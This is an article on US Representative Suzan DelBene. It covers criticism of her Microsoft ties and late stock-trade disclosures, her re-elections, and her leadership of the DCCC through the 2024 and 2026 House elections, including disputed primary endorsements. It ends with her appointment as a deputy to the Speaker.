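DelBene worked on technology law while her husband, Kurt DelBene, held Microsoft stock worth millions of dollars. He was a senior executive at the company until 2013, and later returned as one until September 2021. Roll Call drew attention in 2013 to his sale of between $1 million and $5 million of the stock while she sat on the internet subcommittee. Microsoft's headquarters were in her district, so she also had reason to take an interest in the company as the district's representative.

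DelBene's clearest lapse was reporting stock trades late. Members of Congress must disclose their own and their spouses' trades within 45 days. In June 2023, according to Fox News, DelBene reported two sales of Microsoft stock by her husband, one 288 days after the sale and the other 105 days after. Together they were worth between $1.25 million and $5.5 million. Kedric Payne, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan ethics group, said she had plainly missed the deadline.

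Her spokesperson answered that the sales followed a contract the couple had disclosed in March 2022, after Kurt DelBene took a post at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department had approved the contract, which fixed the price and schedule in advance and which the couple could not change. This is a good defense against any suspicion that the couple timed these sales using inside information, but a weaker one on the reporting deadline, because House guidance requires members to report each sale. DelBene had already co-sponsored a bill in February 2023 to ban members and their spouses from trading individual stocks.

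A broader criticism is that she favoured the technology industry. In June 2021 DelBene and seven other leaders of the New Democrat Coalition wrote a letter asking for hearings on five antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies before a committee voted on them. They said the bills might weaken privacy and cybersecurity (New Democrat Coalition, 2021). Sludge (2021), a news site that covers money in politics, noted that a trade group for Amazon, Google and Facebook had taken a similar position. The site also reported that Microsoft and Amazon, counting their employees and political action committees, were DelBene's two largest sources of contributions in the previous election.

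The committee went ahead with the bills the following week. Microsoft's stake in them was uncertain because the House investigation behind them had left the company out, according to *Top Judiciary Republican takes aim at Microsoft* (Feiner, 2021). Microsoft had a clearer interest in the privacy bill. It had called for a national privacy law, and a software trade group it belonged to backed DelBene's version.

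None of this shows that she acted on Microsoft's behalf. A former technology executive who represents a technology district might well hold these views anyway, and DelBene has presented her business background as expertise. Still, critics had reason to examine her industry ties, because large companies wanted a single national standard and no private lawsuits, and her bill offered both.

### Re-elections

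DelBene won between 55.0% and 59.3% of the vote in her four re-elections from 2014 to 2020. New boundaries then removed the northern counties from her district, and she won 63.5% in 2022, 63.0% in 2024 and 67.5% in 2026.

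## Leading the House Democrats' campaigns, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2022 DelBene's own seat looked safe, and her main job in the party became helping other Democrats get elected. That December Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming leader of the House Democrats, chose her to run the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC) for the 2024 campaign. He later kept her on for 2026.

### How the DCCC works

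The DCCC recruits candidates in districts that Democrats might win, raises money, and decides which races to spend it on. It bases those decisions partly on polls, a district's past votes and a candidate's own fundraising. Its Frontline programme helps sitting Democrats in competitive districts, and its Red to Blue programme helps candidates trying to take seats from Republicans.

Red to Blue candidates get more attention from donors and the media, and a large part of the DCCC's spending (National Journal, *Measuring the historic heights of the blue wave*, 2026). The attention may be worth as much as the money. A donor in Seattle can't easily judge a candidate in rural Iowa, so donors and interest groups often follow the DCCC's lead (Cooper, *Amish Shah wins Democratic congressional primary in Arizona*, 2026). In June 2026 the DCCC expanded the Red to Blue list for the third time, adding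 four candidates (Bullis, *House Democratic campaign arm adds four candidates to flagship program for midterms*, 2026).

The DCCC raised more than $300 million for the 2024 elections, outraising its Republican counterpart. The money came from small online donations, wealthy donors and House Democrats, who pay dues to the committee.

The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee doesn't control all the money spent to support its candidates. House Majority PAC, a separate group allied with the party's House leaders, is a super PAC, so it can accept donations of any size but must decide how to spend them independently of the candidates. Candidates also raise and spend their own money.

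The chair is also a sitting member of Congress, so paid staff under an executive director run the DCCC from day to day. The chair recruits candidates, courts donors, speaks for the committee in public and gives other members jobs in it. In early 2025, for example, DelBene named the regional vice chairs for the 2026 campaign, according to the DCCC. She also had to answer for the DCCC's decisions about which races to fund. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, praised her for being "willing to take that responsibility and run with it", in an interview quoted in DelBene for Congress' *In the wake of 2022 losses Suzan DelBene eyes a comeback*. But the chair, the staff and the party leader discuss funding decisions in private, so outsiders can rarely tell which were hers.

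### Why Jeffries chose her

Jeffries picked DelBene under a new rule that she had sponsored, according to Roll Call's *DelBene tapped to run House Democrats' campaign arm* (2022). House Democrats had elected the DCCC chair since 2016, but in November 2022 they voted 166–38 to let the party leader appoint one again, as Axios reported in *Rep. Suzan DelBene picked to lead House Democrats' campaign arm* (2022). The New Democrat Coalition (2022), which DelBene then chaired, argued that the change would make the DCCC "a stronger organization focused solely on winning back the majority". An elected chair has to spend time seeking colleagues' votes first, and may owe some of them favours afterwards.

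The leader's choice needs other Democrats' approval. They ratified DelBene's appointment two days after Jeffries announced it, according to Diaz in *Jeffries appoints DelBene to chair Democrats' House campaign operation*.

Jeffries pointed to her experience both as a candidate in the DCCC's programs and as one of the committee's leaders. She had been a Red to Blue candidate and then a Frontline member. She had also been the committee's finance co-chair in 2018, when Democrats won the House, and its Frontline co-chair in 2020, when they narrowly kept it. In a statement quoted in The Well News article *Jeffries Taps DelBene to Chair Democrats' House Campaign Arm*, he also said she had been one of the few members to see that Democrats could win Washington's 3rd district in 2022. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's victory there was one of that year's biggest upsets.

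Her safe seat was another advantage. The previous chair, Sean Patrick Maloney, had lost his own New York seat while running the national campaign, and his predecessor, Cheri Bustos, had faced an unexpectedly hard race. DelBene could also raise money from the technology industry. The Hill's *Jeffries taps DelBene to lead House Democrats' campaign arm* described her as having "deep ties to the deep pockets of Silicon Valley".

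### The 2024 and 2026 results

Democrats won 213 House seats in 2022, five short of a majority, and 215 in 2024. They lost their three closest races in 2024, in Iowa, Colorado and Pennsylvania, by about 7,300 votes in total. Winning all three would have given them a majority.

The 2024 result was a failure by the DCCC's own standard, though a respectable one. Democrats gained House seats in a year when Donald Trump won the presidency and Republicans took the Senate, and 13 Democrats won in districts that Trump carried. New maps did not help the party overall, because Republicans gained three seats by redrawing North Carolina's districts, while court-ordered maps in Alabama and Louisiana gave Democrats two.

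Jeffries reappointed DelBene in December 2024, saying there was "no person better to lead our efforts", according to Roll Call's *Rep. Suzan DelBene will continue as DCCC chair for 2026* (2024). Republicans kept their campaign chief as well.

Democrats won the House majority on 3 November 2026. By 22 November they had at least 258 seats, with four races undecided, according to an Associated Press count in ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They had not won so many in a general election since 1992.

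| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats won at the previous election | 213 | 215 |
| Districts on the DCCC's first target list | Just over 30 | 35 |
| Seats won | 215 | At least 258 |
| Net gain | 2 | At least 44 |
| Senate | Republicans gained control | Democrats gained control |

(Adding 44 to 215 gives 259, not 258. The likely reason is that one of the four open races was for a seat Democrats already held.)

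The DCCC's first target lists were about the same length, but the results were very different. Democrats gained more seats in 2026 than the original list had districts, so some gains must have come in districts that the DCCC did not target at first or that new maps had created.

The committee widened its plans as the campaign went on. It ran its first programme aimed at rural voters and targeted heavily Republican districts, according to *How the DCCC expanded the battlefield* (Nir, 2026), an introduction to a podcast interview with two committee officials. In the last weeks it added several candidates in Republican areas to its Red to Blue programme. Such late additions had usually lost in recent elections, but National Journal reported that this pattern did not hold this year.

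### Contested primaries in 2026

The DCCC's most criticised decisions in 2026 were about whom to back in several contested Democratic primaries. By late July, three of its chosen candidates had lost in districts the party badly wanted to win. In California's Central Valley, Jasmeet Bains, a state legislator, lost to Randy Villegas, a progressive. In Maine, Joe Baldacci, a state senator, lost to the less moderate Matt Dunlap. In Arizona's 1st district, Marlene Galán-Woods, a former television journalist, lost to Amish Shah, an emergency doctor, by about 39% to 34%.

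Critics on the left accused the committee of favouring conservative candidates. In *The Democratic Party is pushing for more conservative voices*, Payne (2026) pointed out that one of the committee's favoured candidates had been a Republican as recently as 2018.

Cooper reported that party leaders worried swing voters would find some insurgent candidates too extreme. They also had reason to think Republicans were interfering. Political Wire's *GOP Sparks Fury with Meddling in Democratic Primaries* (2026) quotes an Axios report that three obscure super PACs with progressive-sounding names were supporting left-leaning or scandal-hit Democrats in important districts, apparently because Republicans thought those candidates would be easier to beat. Staying neutral therefore risked letting Republicans influence who won the Democratic nominations.

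Neither argument fits Arizona well. Shah and Galán-Woods were both moderates. Shah had won the 2024 primary, in which Galán-Woods came third, and Shah then lost the general election by only 4 points. The DCCC had stayed out of that primary. This time it endorsed Galán-Woods in May and spent heavily on her, which Shah called "meddling from D.C." Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat in Congress, also criticised the decision, according to Roll Call's *Amish Shah wins Democratic nod for key Arizona seat over DCCC-backed rival* (2026).

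The committee may have thought that Galán-Woods, a former Republican, would do better in a district where Republicans outnumbered Democrats. She made a similar argument herself, and she had the support of Senator Mark Kelly and of EMILY's List, which backs Democratic women who support abortion rights. When the DCCC endorsed Galán-Woods, DelBene praised her experience in journalism. After the primary, DelBene said Shah would "always put his community first" but did not explain why the DCCC had opposed him.

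The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can know how the defeated candidates would have done in November. But the DCCC spent money in Arizona against a Democrat it then had to support, and the endorsement let Shah run against the party establishment. He told supporters that voters in the district wanted this.

### How much credit she deserves for 2026

DelBene has credited the victory to "great candidates" and a focus on the cost of living. She said the DCCC began recruiting in swing districts more than two years before the election (Bertram, 2026, *Rep. Suzan DelBene discusses midterm success, legislative priorities*). Recruiting would then have started before the 2024 election and before Jeffries reappointed her. Some of that work may have carried over from the earlier campaign, since several candidates ran both times.

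The Associated Press put more weight on the voters, describing them as angry over high prices and the war with Iran, worried about corruption and unhappy with Trump. CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) also cited discontent over the cost of living. These explanations are compatible with DelBene's, because a message about prices suits voters angry about them. But most Democratic candidates would surely have talked about prices without the DCCC telling them to.

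Winning the House majority in 2026 is weak evidence of DelBene's skill as DCCC chair. Democrats needed a net gain of only three seats. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm election since 1938 except those of 1998 and 2002, and the average loss since the Second World War is about 25. The Republican president was also unpopular, so almost any competent chair would probably have won.

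The size of the majority is better evidence, but the national mood also seems to explain much of it. Democrats gained nine Senate seats, for a total of 56, although the DCCC plays no part in Senate campaigns. *Democrats Make Deep Gains Across Federal, State, and Local Offices* (Martin, 2026) also reports large gains in state and local offices.

One House race shows how much voters' mood had changed. Chuck Hubbard lost to Virginia Foxx, a long-serving North Carolina Republican, by about 19 points in 2024, then beat her in 2026. Because the candidates were the same, better recruitment can't explain the difference, though more money or a better campaign might explain part of it.

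Redistricting explains less of the 44-seat gain. Texas Republicans redrew their state's map in 2025 to gain up to five seats, California voters approved a Democratic map meant to gain as many, and several other states changed their maps too. Even if Democrats won all five seats targeted in California, those would be a small part of the gain. Republican maps may have produced fewer seats than planned, because a party that spreads its voters across more districts wins each by a smaller margin and can lose many of them in a bad year.

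It is still reasonable to think the DCCC added to the gains. In 2018, during Trump's first term, Democrats gained 40 seats, but Republicans were defending more than 20 districts that Hillary Clinton had carried. After the 2024 election, they held only three that Kamala Harris had carried. To gain 44 seats, Democrats had to win in many places that had recently voted for Trump. A national swing makes such seats winnable, but the party still needs credible candidates with enough money to campaign, and it has to start recruiting them before anyone knows how large the swing will be.

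The late additions to Red to Blue are weaker evidence. The DCCC presumably chose those candidates because polls already showed them doing well, so some would have won without its help.

Ken Martin, who chairs the Democratic National Committee, the party's national organisation, also claimed credit. He sent $1 million a month to state parties, including those in states Democrats had long neglected. Critics complained that this left the national party with far less money than the Republicans. In *DNC Chair Ken Martin Fires Back at Critics*, Rouhandeh (2026) reports that Martin argued after the election that victories in South Carolina, Texas and Kansas had proved him right. His claim has the same weakness as DelBene's, since a large national swing would make almost any strategy look good.

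The DCCC's work probably won Democrats some seats they would not have won on the national mood alone, and DelBene deserves some of the credit as chair. Nobody has a reliable way to count those seats.

### Deputy to the Speaker

DelBene will start her new post in January 2027, when the new Congress meets and the House is expected to elect Jeffries Speaker. His office said in December that the role would give newly elected members "high-level support, staffing and strategic mentorship" (Solender, 2026, *Jeffries creates a kitchen Cabinet of close allies*).

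A new member has to hire staff, open offices, seek committee seats and learn the House's procedures within a few weeks. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat from New York, called the incoming group "one of the largest classes we have seen". DelBene already knows many of its members from their campaigns.

The job is also political, because dozens of Democrats will represent districts that Trump won in 2024, and the majority may depend on whether they keep their seats in 2028. The next DCCC chair will run their re-election campaigns. Jeffries had not yet named that person when he announced DelBene's appointment. Solender listed Brad Schneider of Illinois and Greg Stanton of Arizona as possible candidates.

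DelBene's new post is outside the elected leadership. *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 18 November House Democrats chose Katherine Clark, Pete Aguilar, Ted Lieu and Joe Neguse for leadership positions. DelBene's authority will come from Jeffries, who has now given her three appointments in four years, so her influence will depend largely on how much he relies on her.

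The title is new, but Pelosi created similar posts when she was first Speaker, from 2007 to 2011. She made Xavier Becerra of California Assistant to the Speaker in 2007. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland held the same title from 2009, while also chairing the DCCC.
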